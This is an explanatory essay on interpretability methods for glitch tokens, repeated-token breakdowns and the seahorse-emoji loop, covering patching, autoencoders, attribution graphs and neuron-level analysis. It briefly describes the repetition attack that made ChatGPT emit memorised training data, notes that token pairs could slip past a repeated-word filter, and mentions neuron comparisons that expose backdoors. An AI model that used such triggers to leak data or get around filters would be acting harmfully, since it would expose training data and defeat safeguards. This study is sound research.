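Activation patching directly tests whether an internal state affects a model's answer. The investigator runs the model on two prompts, saves the state from one run and puts it in the same place in the other. The rest of the model then runs as usual, and a change in the answer shows that the state affects it.

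Suppose that after " qzx" the toy model's attention layer adds (1, 0) and its feed-forward layer adds (2, 0), so the model predicts " cat" instead of " sat". The investigator can copy either layer's output into this run from the run that ended in " cat", where attention added (0, 1) and the feed-forward layer added (1, 3). For simplicity, assume that the feed-forward layer still adds (2, 0) when only the attention output changes.

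| Run | Final stream | Logit of " sat" minus logit of " cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Ends in " cat" | (3, 4) | +0.40 |
| Ends in " qzx" | (3.1, 0.1) | −1.93 |
| " qzx", attention output copied | (2.1, 1.1) | −0.84 |
| " qzx", feed-forward output copied | (2.1, 3.1) | +0.53 |

Copying the attention output narrows the gap between the two logits, but only copying the feed-forward output restores " sat". The logit difference is more informative than the winning token alone, which would not have shown the attention layer's contribution.

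A glitch token suits this method because an investigator can replace it with one ordinary token without shifting any positions. One prompt might ask GPT-J to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp" and another might ask for " expectation", which it can repeat. Copying the state at the token's position from the second run into the first should make the model answer " expectation", as long as the copy happens before attention heads have moved the token's identity to other positions. The investigator can try each layer in turn to find where copying stops working, then look for the attention heads that moved the information. This experiment shows where an ordinary token's identity travels. To find where the glitch token's identity is lost, the investigator would also copy states from the first run into the second and see at which layer they start to stop the model from repeating " expectation".

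Activation patching, which *Steering off Course* (2025) credits to Vig and colleagues (2020), locates a cause but doesn't show what the copied state represents. Researchers use tools such as sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs to try to find that out. A technique that works in one model may fail in another. *Steering off Course* tested three steering methods, all derived from patching or the logit lens, on 36 models from 14 families, and the results varied widely.

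### Why a run of identical words breaks a model

The most fully developed explanation of a strange trigger so far concerns repetition. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues found that if ChatGPT repeated one word for long enough, it would stop and write something else, including text memorised from its training data. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025), Yona, Shumailov and colleagues traced the problem in open models to attention sinks.

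Attention is a weighted average. At each position, an attention head compares that position's query with the keys of the same position and all earlier ones. It turns the results into weights that add up to 1 and returns the average of the corresponding value vectors, using those weights:

oᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ, with Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ = 1.

A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to retrieve still has to put its attention somewhere. Models learn to put it on the first token, which is called the attention sink. The sink helps them write fluently. In most layers of the smallest GPT-2, tokens in the second half of a 40-token text put an average of 56 percent of their attention on the first token.

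To form a sink, Llama 2 must detect which token comes first, but it has no direct signal of absolute position. According to Yona and colleagues, its first attention layer uses heads that attend more to tokens unlike the current one. The first token can attend only to itself, so it gets its own value vector back unmixed, while later tokens get a mixture of other tokens' values. The layer therefore detects whether a token is alone rather than its position.

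In a long run of identical tokens, almost everything a token can attend to is a copy of itself. Llama 2 encodes position by rotating queries and keys, which changes how much attention each copy gets but not its value vector. Averaging the copies' value vectors therefore gives the same result as if the token were alone.

Only the text before the run makes a difference, and its influence fades. If all positions received equal attention, five introductory tokens would have half the weight after five repeats and 0.5 percent after 1,000. Yona and colleagues prove a general version. Let k be the number of tokens before the run, n the number of repeats and r the length of the longest value vector. After one attention layer, the state of the last repeat differs from that of the same token alone by at most

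2rk · exp(δ)/n,

where δ depends on the attention weights. For any fixed model and introduction, this shrinks to zero as n grows. The same holds after any number of layers, because each layer turns a small enough difference in its input into a small difference in its output. They checked the first layer of Llama 2 with up to 500 repeats of "cat", "dog", "the" and "bla", and the states visibly converged.

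A few neurons then turn the similarity into a sink. In Llama 2 7B, neurons 7890 and 10411 in the second feed-forward layer respond strongly to the first token and add very large values to its residual stream, which draws attention in later layers. They respond to long runs of repeated tokens in the same way. Yona and colleagues found such neurons in four models:

| Model | Repeats needed to create a sink | Neurons responsible |
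|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 450 | 7003 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,000 | 7890, 10411 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 4,000 | 198, 2427 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 1,200 | 7310, 8572 |

Later layers therefore process a token in the middle of a run much as they would the start of a new text. This makes it less surprising that the model stops repeating and starts writing about something else.

### Tests and a repair

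To find the neurons, Yona and colleagues ranked them by how much each added to the residual stream at the first token, then set the strongest candidates to zero. This sharply reduced the size of the states at both the start of the text and the repeated tokens, so the same neurons produce the large states in both places.

Yona and colleagues also used the explanation to predict a new trigger. In Llama 2, different attention heads respond to different groups of tokens, so two distinct tokens from one group should disrupt that group's head much as two copies of one token would. "Sch" and "Com" are both in head 4's group. On the input "Sch Com", the states after the second feed-forward layer had lengths of 18.4 and 16.5, far above those of ordinary tokens. "elements description", from another group, had a similar effect. A filter that blocks repeated words would miss both pairs. These results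 are strong evidence for the part of the explanation about sinks, although the team did not measure how often such pairs make the model's output go wrong.

Their repair changes one neuron. It records the activity of neuron 7890 at the second token of the input, where a sink normally doesn't form, and uses that value at every later position. The first token keeps its sink, and no other position can acquire one through this neuron. On five standard benchmarks, the Llama models' scores changed by less than one point in nine of ten cases and fell by 1.8 points in the tenth. Mistral's scores fell on all five, by 0.5 to 1.1 points.

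The evidence that the repair restores repetition consists of example outputs, with no success rate over many prompts. So the link from the neuron to the sink has better support than the link from the sink to the breakdown. The explanation also doesn't account for why long runs of "Another", "bit" and "dust" fail to create sinks in Llama 2.

It also doesn't predict what the model will write once repetition fails. After 50 repeats of "as", Pythia 12B described how a 3D printer slices a model into layers, and Yona and colleagues matched this to a web page in its training data. But the passage paraphrases a common explanation, so the match is weak evidence of memorisation. The researchers say it remains unclear how sinks lead to leaked training data.

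### How the explanation has held up

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) later found the same neuron in Llama 2 by a different method. In *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, they looked for feed-forward neurons with unusually large weights, and neuron 7890 stood out. They also confirmed that it responds to the first token and hardly at all to later ones.

Their explanation of why the first token is special relies on averaging. If a head averages 100 unrelated value vectors equally, the result typically deviates from the mean a tenth as much as a single vector. The first token has nothing to average with, so its deviation stays at full size. Averaging identical vectors doesn't shrink their deviation either, which Li, Jiang and colleagues offer as the reason repeated tokens set off the same neuron.

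They tested this by preventing the token at index 10 from attending to anything before it. It immediately became a sink. They got the same result by exaggerating how far its attention output o deviated from the average output μ:

o′ = μ + λ(o − μ).

Multiplying the whole vector by λ, which lengthens it without singling out its deviation, did not create a sink. Both interventions also worked in Llama 3 8B.

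The next step repeats the calculation at the start of this section with one coordinate in place of the centroid. Neuron 7890 writes mainly to a few coordinates, including 2533. After the next normalisation, coordinate 2533 has a size of 1.26 at the first token, compared with about 0.005 for the average coordinate. Normalisation makes almost everything else about the token negligible, so the first token has nearly the same key in every text, and many heads have queries that align with that key.

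Both explanations depend on a token getting its own value back, but averaging alone doesn't make it obvious why "Sch Com" creates a sink when most pairs of different words don't. The grouping of tokens by attention head explains this better. However, Yona and colleagues note that, among the models they studied, only Llama 2's first attention layer behaved this way.

In GPT-2, sinks arise in another way. Ran-Milo and colleagues measured the share of attention that goes to the first position while they altered one part of the smallest GPT-2 at a time:

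| Change | Attention to first position |
|---|---|
| None | 56.3% |
| Blank the first token's embedding | 56.1% |
| Replace the first position vector with the second | 1.7% |
| Swap the first two position signals as the feed-forward layer transforms them | 3.5% |
| Swap the first two raw position vectors at the same point | 55.7% |
| Remove the learned bias from all queries | 25.1% |
| Zero the key weights for three coordinates where the position signal is largest | 36.7% |
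| Zero the key weights for three random coordinates | 56.3% |

The two swaps are a good example of patching with a control. Both exchange information between the same two positions, but only one moves the signal that later layers depend on. Without the control, we couldn't rule out that the drop to 3.5 percent was a side effect of disturbing the model at that point.

GPT-2's sink depends on the position vector and hardly at all on which token comes first. A word at position 500 has a different position vector from the first token, so repeating it should not imitate the start of a text. The theorem about repeated tokens assumes that position affects only queries and keys, so it doesn't cover GPT-2. Ran-Milo and colleagues add that other architectures lack at least one of the parts they identified and still have sinks, so no single mechanism can explain them all. An investigator who has explained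 a failure in Llama 2 therefore has to trace it again in a model with a different design.

### The seahorse emoji

Repetition goes wrong because the layers build the wrong state. A model can also fail after building a suitable state if no token matches it. In 2025, users found that asking ChatGPT whether there is a seahorse emoji could make it produce a long string of wrong emojis and corrections. Heise online's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* describes it offering horses, unicorns and sea creatures. Claude did little better, while Gemini and Meta AI answered correctly.

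There is no seahorse emoji, and a formal proposal to add one failed in 2018. In *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?*, the AI researcher Theia Vogel used the logit lens to explain the loop. Vogel suggests that models may have picked up the mistake from the many people who remember seeing the emoji. They may instead infer that it exists because many other sea animals have one.

The lens readings show the model assembling a state that combines "seahorse" with "emoji". According to an explanation that *Is there a seahorse emoji?* attributes to Brian Huang, the model would produce a real emoji in the same way, and its final state only has to resemble the unembedding of the right token. For a seahorse, no token matches exactly, so the unembedding step selects a similar one, such as a fish emoji.

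A toy example with three coordinates, for "sea creature", "horse" and "emoji", shows how this happens. Suppose the final state is (1, 0.8, 1.2).

| Possible output | Unembedding | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| Fish emoji | (1, 0, 1) | 2.2 |
| Horse emoji | (0, 1, 1) | 2.0 |
| The word " seahorse" | (1, 1, 0) | 1.8 |
| Seahorse emoji, if it existed | (1, 1, 1) | 3.0 |

The state would have scored the missing emoji well above the others, had it existed. Without it, the fish scores highest by a small margin, and a slight change in the state would produce the horse instead.

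A tokenizer may split an emoji into several tokens. The standard encodings of the fish and the horse's face have the same first three bytes and differ only in the fourth. If the tokenizer splits them there, the model can commit to an animal emoji before it generates the token that determines which animal appears. No final byte produces a seahorse. Once the wrong emoji is in the text, the model processes it as input, which could explain why it corrects itself and then fails again for the same reason.

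The logit lens evidence is suggestive rather than causal. A direct test would add a token to an open model, with an unembedding built from the "seahorse" and "emoji" directions, and check whether the model outputs it. If it did, and the loop stopped, the missing token would be the cause of the loop.

A glitch token is a different case, because the vocabulary does contain the right answer. But the same check of what the final state points to would help show whether a failure to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp" arises at the output or earlier.

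### Why these cases were easier

Both investigations used models with public weights. Outsiders could not examine ChatGPT's internals to find out why it replied "distribute" or why it failed to keep repeating a word. But Llama and Mistral failed at repetition in a similar way, and Yona and colleagues could alter the neurons in those models.

Repeating any of many different words also causes the same failure, and the few words that don't cause it can serve as controls. The number of repeats can rise from one to thousands, so an investigator can watch the state grow and see when the neurons begin to respond. A single rare token can't be varied this way because it is either in the prompt or not. The 133 tokens that Rumbelow and Watkins judged "truly weird" only partly make up for this, because they produce many different replies. The seahorse case has only one missing emoji, but every real emoji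 can show what happens when the same process succeeds.

The parts of the model that failed also process normal text. Neuron 7890 responds to the first token of any text, so investigators could learn what it does from ordinary inputs and then look for what else activates it. The process behind the seahorse loop also produces correct emojis in ordinary use. A model never learned how to respond to a token that was absent from its training data, so it may have no component devoted to that token. Copying is the most promising place to start, because models do it constantly and an investigator can compare a successful copy with a failed one, layer by layer.

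One reader of *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* asked for the cosine similarity between " SolidGoldMagikarp" and "distribute", which anyone with the weights can compute in one line of code.

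## What interpretability tools can and cannot read on unusual inputs

Patching can locate the internal state that makes GPT-J fail on " SolidGoldMagikarp", but that state is a list of 4,096 numbers, and an investigator still has to work out what they represent. The usual tools for this convert the state into a few readable parts. Researchers fit and test these tools on ordinary text, so the tools are harder to use on a rare trigger.

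### How a sparse autoencoder gets its features

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites a model's internal state as a sum of a few directions, known as features. An encoder turns the state x into a long list of numbers z, most of them zero. A decoder then turns z back into an approximation of x:

z = f(Wx + b), x̂ = Dz.

Each column of D is the direction of one feature, and the matching entry of z is that feature's strength. Training minimises

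‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ,

averaged over many positions in ordinary text. The first term penalises inaccurate copies. The second penalises the use of many features, and λ sets the balance. (A common variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries of z.) Researchers then label each feature by reading the passages where it is strongest.

An autoencoder can miss most of an unfamiliar state. For example, suppose a stream has three coordinates and the autoencoder has two features, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which are enough if ordinary text never uses the third coordinate. If a glitch token produces the state (1, 0, 2), the closest reconstruction is (1, 0, 0). The reconstruction error, (0, 0, 2), has 80 percent of the state's squared length, but the output is one familiar feature at an ordinary strength. An investigator who doesn't compute the error would have no reason to suspect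 that anything was missing.

The main obstacle to a rare token getting its own feature is the autoencoder's limited number of features. Suppose a feature for a token found once in a billion positions would reduce the squared error by 100 each time the token appears. The average loss would fall by 10⁻⁷. If the same feature instead reduced the error on a common pattern, found at one position in 100, by 0.001, the average loss would fall by 10⁻⁵, a hundred times as much. The sparsity penalty is not the main obstacle, because the penalty and the reconstruction error both count in proportion to how often a state occurs.

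The token may also be missing from the autoencoder's training data. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained most of their autoencoders on 100 million tokens of text. A token that occurs once in a billion has about a 90 percent chance of being absent from a sample that size.

### Measured errors

Measurements mostly show that autoencoders reconstruct rare or unfamiliar inputs less accurately. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports that reconstruction error falls as a sequence of tokens becomes more frequent. The most common tokens each get their own feature, while less common ones share features with tokens of similar meaning. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trained a small GPT-2-style model and its autoencoders on the same 650 million tokens of simple stories. The autoencoders needed more features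 to describe inputs unlike those stories, and their errors on these inputs were often larger.

The same difficulty occurs with image models. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) looked for a feature that responds to birds with purple undersides, but none of the four images retrieved for it showed such a bird. The dataset has very few of these birds, apparently too few for the autoencoder to learn a feature for them.

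However, some unusual states are easy to reconstruct. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) examined outlier tokens in image models, which have very large internal states. In one CLIP model, the autoencoder missed 9.9 percent of the variance over all tokens but only 2.1 percent over the outliers, and it used 13 features for an outlier compared with 30 for an average token. The outliers probably resemble one another and appear in many images, and training on squared error gives large vectors extra weight. The huge states at the start of a text in a language model might be easy to reconstruct for the same reasons. If a glitch token activated the neurons that create those states, an autoencoder could reconstruct the result very accurately without preserving any information about which token it was.

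Larger autoencoders reduce only part of the error. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) splits the error into a part that a linear formula can predict from the state and a part that it can't. As the number of features grew, the predictable part shrank but the rest stayed mostly constant.

*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes training specialised autoencoders to capture rare concepts. An investigator could try something similar by placing the trigger in thousands of prompts and fitting an autoencoder to the states it produces. But these states may all lie close to one direction, and then even a perfect reconstruction doesn't settle which features are right. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves this for states that lie exactly on one line. For the state (1, 0, 0), one autoencoder could use the features

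(0.17, 0.98, 0) and (0.17, −0.98, 0),

each at a strength of 2.88, so that the second coordinates cancel. Another could use (0.17, 0, 0.98) and (0.17, 0, −0.98) at the same strengths. Both copies are exact, but each feature in one autoencoder is nearly perpendicular to both features in the other, so their labels could be completely unrelated. Removing one feature would also change the state by 2.88 times its original length, which could break the model's output whether or not the feature meant anything.

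Features that rarely respond can also be misleading. In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, more than half of an autoencoder's features were active on fewer than one token in 10,000. Their encoder directions were almost all the same, and 95 percent of them responded to a single input, although they looked like detectors for thousands of rare things. If a trigger activates hundreds of rare features at once, the investigator should check whether they are copies of one feature.

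### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is meant to show how a model got from the prompt to its answer, whereas an autoencoder describes only one state. Anthropic's version uses transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one. The transcoder's features replace the neurons, and the graph's arrows show how strongly each active feature raises or lowers other features and the final logits on this prompt.

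Because the transcoder's predictions are never exact, the graph includes error terms, each equal to a layer's real output minus its predicted output. These terms make the contributions add up to the model's actual logits. An error term has arrows leading out but none leading in, so the graph does not show what produced it.

The toy model shows how such a graph could fail on " qzx". Suppose a transcoder has learned the feed-forward layer well on ordinary text. After " cat" the layer adds (1, 3), and the transcoder predicts (0.9, 2.8). After " qzx" the layer adds (2, 0), as in the patching example, but the transcoder predicts only (0.3, 0.1). The winning logit then breaks down as follows:

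| Contribution from | " sat" after " cat" | " cat" after " qzx" |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0% | 3% |
| Attention | 25% | 32% |
| Transcoder features | 70% | 10% |
| Error term | 5% | 55% |

For the ordinary token, the features explain most of the answer. For " qzx", the graph correctly shows that the largest contribution comes from the feed-forward layer, but it gives no readable reason for it. The features alone might still suggest a plausible explanation, so an investigator should check how much of the output comes from the error terms before interpreting anything else.

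These graphs also take attention patterns from the real run as given and don't explain why a head attended where it did. This is a serious gap when studying why a model can't repeat a token, because attention carries the token's identity to the position where the model should repeat it.

### Readable features in random networks

Even a small error and a clear label would not show that a feature reflects something the model learned. Heap and colleagues compared autoencoders for trained Pythia models with autoencoders for versions with random weights. Some of these versions were Pythia at step 0, before any training. For others, the researchers replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, in some cases leaving the embeddings unchanged.

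Each feature's score came from a test using Llama 3.1 70B. The model described the feature from passages where it was active, then used that description to judge whether the tokens marked in other passages were where the feature was active. The test covered 100 features from each autoencoder. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was clearer in the smallest models.

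As a control, Heap and colleagues fed the trained model a new random vector every time a token appeared, so that no token had a consistent embedding. Scores fell almost to chance. Consistent embeddings therefore explain much of the result, because a random network still receives the same vector whenever a given token appears, and an autoencoder can pick out that token at later layers. Features in the random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, while those in the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract features.

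In a model with untied embeddings, a token absent from the training data also has an input embedding that is little more than its random starting value. If an autoencoder's training text includes the token often enough, one feature may respond only to " SolidGoldMagikarp". A description of that feature would score perfectly, but the feature would show only that the model had received the token. For Pythia, an investigator could repeat the analysis on the step-0 weights, from before training. If the same feature appeared there, it would not be evidence of anything the model learned in training.

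In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue for such comparisons generally, and propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against specific alternatives. The title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard brain-scan analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. The autoencoder needs a baseline too, since *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* found that even untrained autoencoders matched more human concepts as they got larger.

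### Connections that ordinary text never uses

An attribution graph covers only one prompt. If researchers could read a model's weights directly, their description would also cover prompts nobody had tried, which is what they need to explain a rare trigger. One obstacle is interference weights, which are useless or harmful connections between a model's parts that arise because the parts have to share a limited number of dimensions.

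In August 2026, Turner, Wu and Batson of Anthropic measured these weights in a very small transformer (*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*). The model has one attention layer with four heads, one feed-forward layer with 1,024 neurons, a residual stream of 256 dimensions and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They trained it on about 98 million tokens of English and code, and trained a transcoder with 4,096 features on its feed-forward layer. Because the model has no layer normalisation, multiplying its matrices together gives the direct effect of any part on any other.

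Turner and colleagues call these direct effects virtual weights. In the toy model, if we ignore normalisation, the virtual weight from " qzx" to the logit of " cat" is (0.1, 0.1) · (2, 0) = 0.2. The real model has 2.9 million parameters, which give 331 million virtual weights among its tokens, positions, features and logits.

The connections from tokens straight to logits show why interference is unavoidable. There are about 16.8 million of them (4,096 × 4,096), but the embeddings and unembeddings that produce them contain only about 2.1 million numbers. Training can't set each connection separately, so an adjustment that improves one also changes others.

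One example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". After "IN", the model correctly predicts "E", although none of the three routes to the output ranks "E" first. The top-scoring token is " Mrs" on the direct route from the input, "ely" through attention and "ATION" through the feed-forward layer, but all three routes give "E" a fairly high score. The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text.

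Turner and colleagues gave each weight two scores. Effectiveness estimates how much the weight changes the model's output probabilities. For a weight w that feeds the logit of token j, it is

½ w² · E[s² pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)],

where s is the strength of the source, pⱼ is the probability of token j, and E is the average over the text. A large weight can be ineffective if its target is never likely. With s = 1, a weight of 3 towards a token with a probability of one in a million scores 0.0000045, while a weight of 1 towards a token with a probability of 30 percent scores 0.105, about 23,000 times as much.

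Helpfulness is the average rise in the model's loss when the researchers remove the weight. For the same kind of weight, this is

E[log(1 − pⱼ(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw · 1(j is correct)],

where the last factor is 1 if token j comes next and 0 otherwise. If j never comes next, as with "utions" after "IN", only the logarithm remains. It is negative for any positive weight, so removing the weight lowers the loss and the weight counts as harmful.

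They measured effectiveness for every virtual weight over 537 million tokens, and helpfulness for a sample of 7,765 weights over a billion tokens. A weight's size was a poor guide to its usefulness. The weight from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". A feature for word endings in French and other European languages had its largest weights on Arabic-script tokens. The largest weights in a feature for Chinese text, however, were sensible and helpful.

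Effectiveness was a better guide. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, and within each family of connections the top helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. But helpful and harmful weights were mixed in the middle of the range. Removing the least effective 70 percent of virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01, from about 3.38, and removing 85 percent raised it by 0.07. That still left tens of millions of weights to interpret in a one-layer model. In the sample, 47.6 percent of weights had positive average helpfulness, so a better way of choosing which to remove might not leave a much smaller model.

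Both scores are averages over ordinary text, so they can miss the connections that a rare trigger activates. If a token never occurs in that text, s is always 0 for its connections, and their effectiveness and helpfulness are exactly 0, however large the weights are. A researcher who removed weights in order of effectiveness, starting with the lowest, would delete these first.

Interference between familiar parts of the model could also cause errors. In ordinary text, other routes push "utions" down whenever "IN" pushes it up. An odd input might activate the part that pushes up a wrong token without activating the parts that normally push it down. In earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic found many pairs of features that share a virtual weight but were never active together in millions of tokens. A glitch token might activate both. Turner and colleagues did not test unusual inputs,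 so this is an inference from how interference works. It would explain how a model can produce a confident answer that nothing in its training supports.

*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (2025) suggests that researchers' ability to describe a whole model from its weights may depend on whether they can ignore interference. A description that leaves out interference could be accurate on nearly all ordinary text and still fail on a rare trigger such as " SolidGoldMagikarp".

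### What adding up the residual stream proves

Reading contributions off an attribution graph or the logit lens relies on every layer adding its output to the residual stream. Researchers often call the stream linear for this reason. John Hewitt argues in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* that this addition does not justify much. The final state is the sum of what all the layers added, but changing the state at an early layer changes the input to every later layer, and therefore what those layers add. The change at the end need not resemble the change at the start, mainly because of the feed-forward layers and the normalisation.

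In the toy graph for " qzx", the error term accounted for 55 percent of the logit of " cat", but removing it lowers that logit only from 2.00 to 1.98. Without the error, the final stream is (1.4, 0.2) instead of (3.1, 0.1), and normalisation then scales up what is left. The percentages correctly described the sum on that run, but they don't predict the effect of removing a part.

Hewitt adds that any neural network can be written as a sum of its layers' outputs if some of them are multiplied by zero, so being able to write a model this way proves little. Only the last step is straightforward, since the logits are a linear function of the final normalised state. Hewitt doesn't dispute that adding a vector to the stream often changes a model's behaviour in a sensible way. This may work because residual connections make it easier for training to find functions that respond this way. In that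 case, the support for each method comes from experiments, and experiments on ordinary prompts are weak support for using the method on a token the layers have never processed.

### Reading neurons directly

Late in 2026, several groups argued that researchers could read a model's neurons directly instead of using learned features. The usual objection is that a single neuron responds to many unrelated things. This was usually explained by superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues that researchers misread the evidence. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, which counted a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, about 90 percent had one main job, another 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. Cammarata attributes much of the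 apparent confusion to neurons branching out into related concepts during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself".

For rare triggers, neurons have an advantage over an autoencoder. A feed-forward layer's output is the sum of its neurons' output vectors, each multiplied by that neuron's activation (plus a fixed bias in some models). This holds for any input, so there is no reconstruction error that could hide the cause of the failure. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found neurons to be as sparse a set of building blocks as autoencoder features, and built a circuit-tracing method on them.

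A description of a neuron's output is also easier to apply to a strange input than a description of what activates it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds "John" to the prediction in two unrelated contexts, a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. An automatic description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention "John". They found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. If a glitch token activated the "John" neuron in the same direction, the neuron would add the same vector as usual, even if the prompt had nothing to do with anyone named John. Hewitt's argument still applies to what later layers would do with that vector.

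Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many feed-forward blocks. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in these blocks, the loss rose by only 2.9 percent. AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons, and a judge using a description could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy.

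inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the first measurement on 23 open models and found that the number of neurons needed rises with size. To stay within the same 2.9 percent, the smallest Gemma 3 model needs about 14,000 neurons per token and the largest about 286,000. Even if each of those neurons is readable, an explanation that lists hundreds of thousands of them is not much use without a way to find the few that matter.

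An average loss also barely reflects rare inputs. If switching off the weaker activations raised the loss by 10 on one token in a million, the average would rise by only 0.00001. Weak activations may be especially important for a glitch token. In an untied model, an absent token's nearly random embedding is unlikely to match any one neuron's input weights closely, so the token might produce many weak activations in the first layer instead of a few strong ones. Tigges and colleagues found that they could describe strong activations more precisely than weak ones.

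Their study does include rare behaviour. They group the contexts in which a neuron is active into modes, according to what the neuron does there, and one neuron for Colorado has a rare second mode for tornadoes. But researchers can find a rare mode only if their text contains examples of it. Tigges and colleagues compared neuron activations with those in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. A mode that appears on average once in 100 million tokens would occur about 100 times there. One that appears on average once in 10 billion has about a 37 percent chance of not occurring at all, and a mode that is activated only by a token missing from the corpus will not occur.

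The agents used the descriptions to write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in the 10-billion-token corpus, so the descriptions remain useful for some text more extreme than the examples. But these passages probably exaggerate what a neuron already responds to. A glitch token poses the reverse problem, where the investigator knows the input and has to predict which neurons it will activate.

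Interpretability tools are more promising for planted triggers than for under-trained tokens. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron before fine-tuning, and used the differences to help an auditor find hidden behaviour, including backdoors. This works because training on the hidden behaviour changes the weights, while an under-trained token leaves no such change to look for.

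testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts lie behind the results of Tigges and colleagues, and proposes trying the methods on gibberish, glitch tokens and prompts such as "see the below". The suggested standard is whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than simply reading the prompt does. Llama 3.1 8B would be a convenient place to start, because Shone and Dunlap have already examined its neurons and Tang and colleagues have identified its glitch tokens. An investigator could record which neurons a few hundred of those tokens activate, predict the wrong answers from the neurons' output vectors, and count how many predictions come true.

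## Why one particular output appears

The most striking replies to a glitch token came from GPT-3, whose weights OpenAI never released. Its token 37,444 is " petertodd", with a leading space, which comes from the username of a Bitcoin developer. In early 2023, Watkins added "immediately" to a request that GPT-3 repeat the token. The model replied in hyphenated capital letters that spelled "nothing is fair in this world of madness". The same wording produced nothing notable with other glitch tokens, so Watkins began to study this one separately. Watkins concluded that mathematics might explain why the token made GPT-3 behave erratically, but not why it behaved in this particular way.

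### What GPT-3 wrote about " petertodd"

Watkins tested three versions of GPT-3: the base model davinci, davinci-instruct-beta and the later text-davinci-003. In one prompt, Watkins asked davinci-instruct-beta which character from a given story or tradition was most closely related to " petertodd". Watkins ran this prompt 250 times for each setting.

| Setting | Most common answers out of 250 |
|---|---|
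| Doctor Who | The Master 151, The Doctor 55 |
| Star Wars | Darth Sidious 93, Jar Jar Binks 40 |
| The Lord of the Rings | Sauron 78, Gollum 71 |
| The Bible | Satan 75, Judas Iscariot 22 |
| Greek mythology | Prometheus 60, Eris and Hades about 12 each |

When Watkins had the same model continue a tale about " petertodd", almost 20 percent of 250 stories involved ruling or destroying the world. Entropy also came up often, though Watkins gives no count.

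Without the same counts for another token, we can't tell how unusual the villains are. Satan and Sauron might be common answers for any unfamiliar name. The prompt's wording also matters. "So what's the deal with" suggests that something is wrong, and it drew replies about tyrants and antagonists. A neutral question about the string drew "nanometre", "neutrino" and "nebulous", which have little in common except their first letter.

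The best-controlled result is that text-davinci-003 associated " petertodd" with AI. Watkins asked the model what would happen if " petertodd" steered human civilisation. Almost 60 percent of the replies mentioned AI or algorithms, and almost 25 percent mentioned Ultron, a robot villain from comic books. With " gmaxwell", a glitch token from another Bitcoin developer's username, about 4 percent mentioned AI and none mentioned Ultron. The rates were similarly low for the invented name "petertogg". So neither the link to Bitcoin nor being a glitch token is enough to explain the association.

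But the associations changed between versions. The base model called " petertodd" an anti-hero, and text-davinci-003 called it a hero. Among biblical figures, text-davinci-003 chose the priest Melchizedek instead of Satan. When Watkins asked it for 2,000 poems about " petertodd", 52 percent mentioned " Leilan", another glitch token, and only twelve mentioned " petertodd".

### Fixed answers

Other glitch tokens often produced the same few strings. Besides " newcom", which appeared in about 15 percent of GPT-3's replies, Rumbelow and Watkins often saw "slaught", "senal" and " volunte". For example, when asked to repeat "GoldMagikarp", the model replied with "slaught" to one wording of the request and "senal" to another. They suggested that these strings might have "privileged positions" in GPT-3's embedding space, but they weren't sure what that would mean.

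A more specific possibility is that the four strings appear because the model seldom had to predict them in training. All four are fragments of longer words (newcomer, slaughter, arsenal and volunteer), which byte-pair encoding leaves in the vocabulary. If they were rarely predicted, training would have pushed their unembeddings away from whatever the model's final states usually have in common. A glitch token that produced a final state without this common part would then raise the logits of many rarely used tokens together. This might also explain why GPT-3 sometimes answered one glitch token with another. Which fragment scored highest would depend on the model, and GPT-2 and GPT-J show no sign of favouring " newcom". This explanation is a guess, and testing it would require GPT-3's weights.

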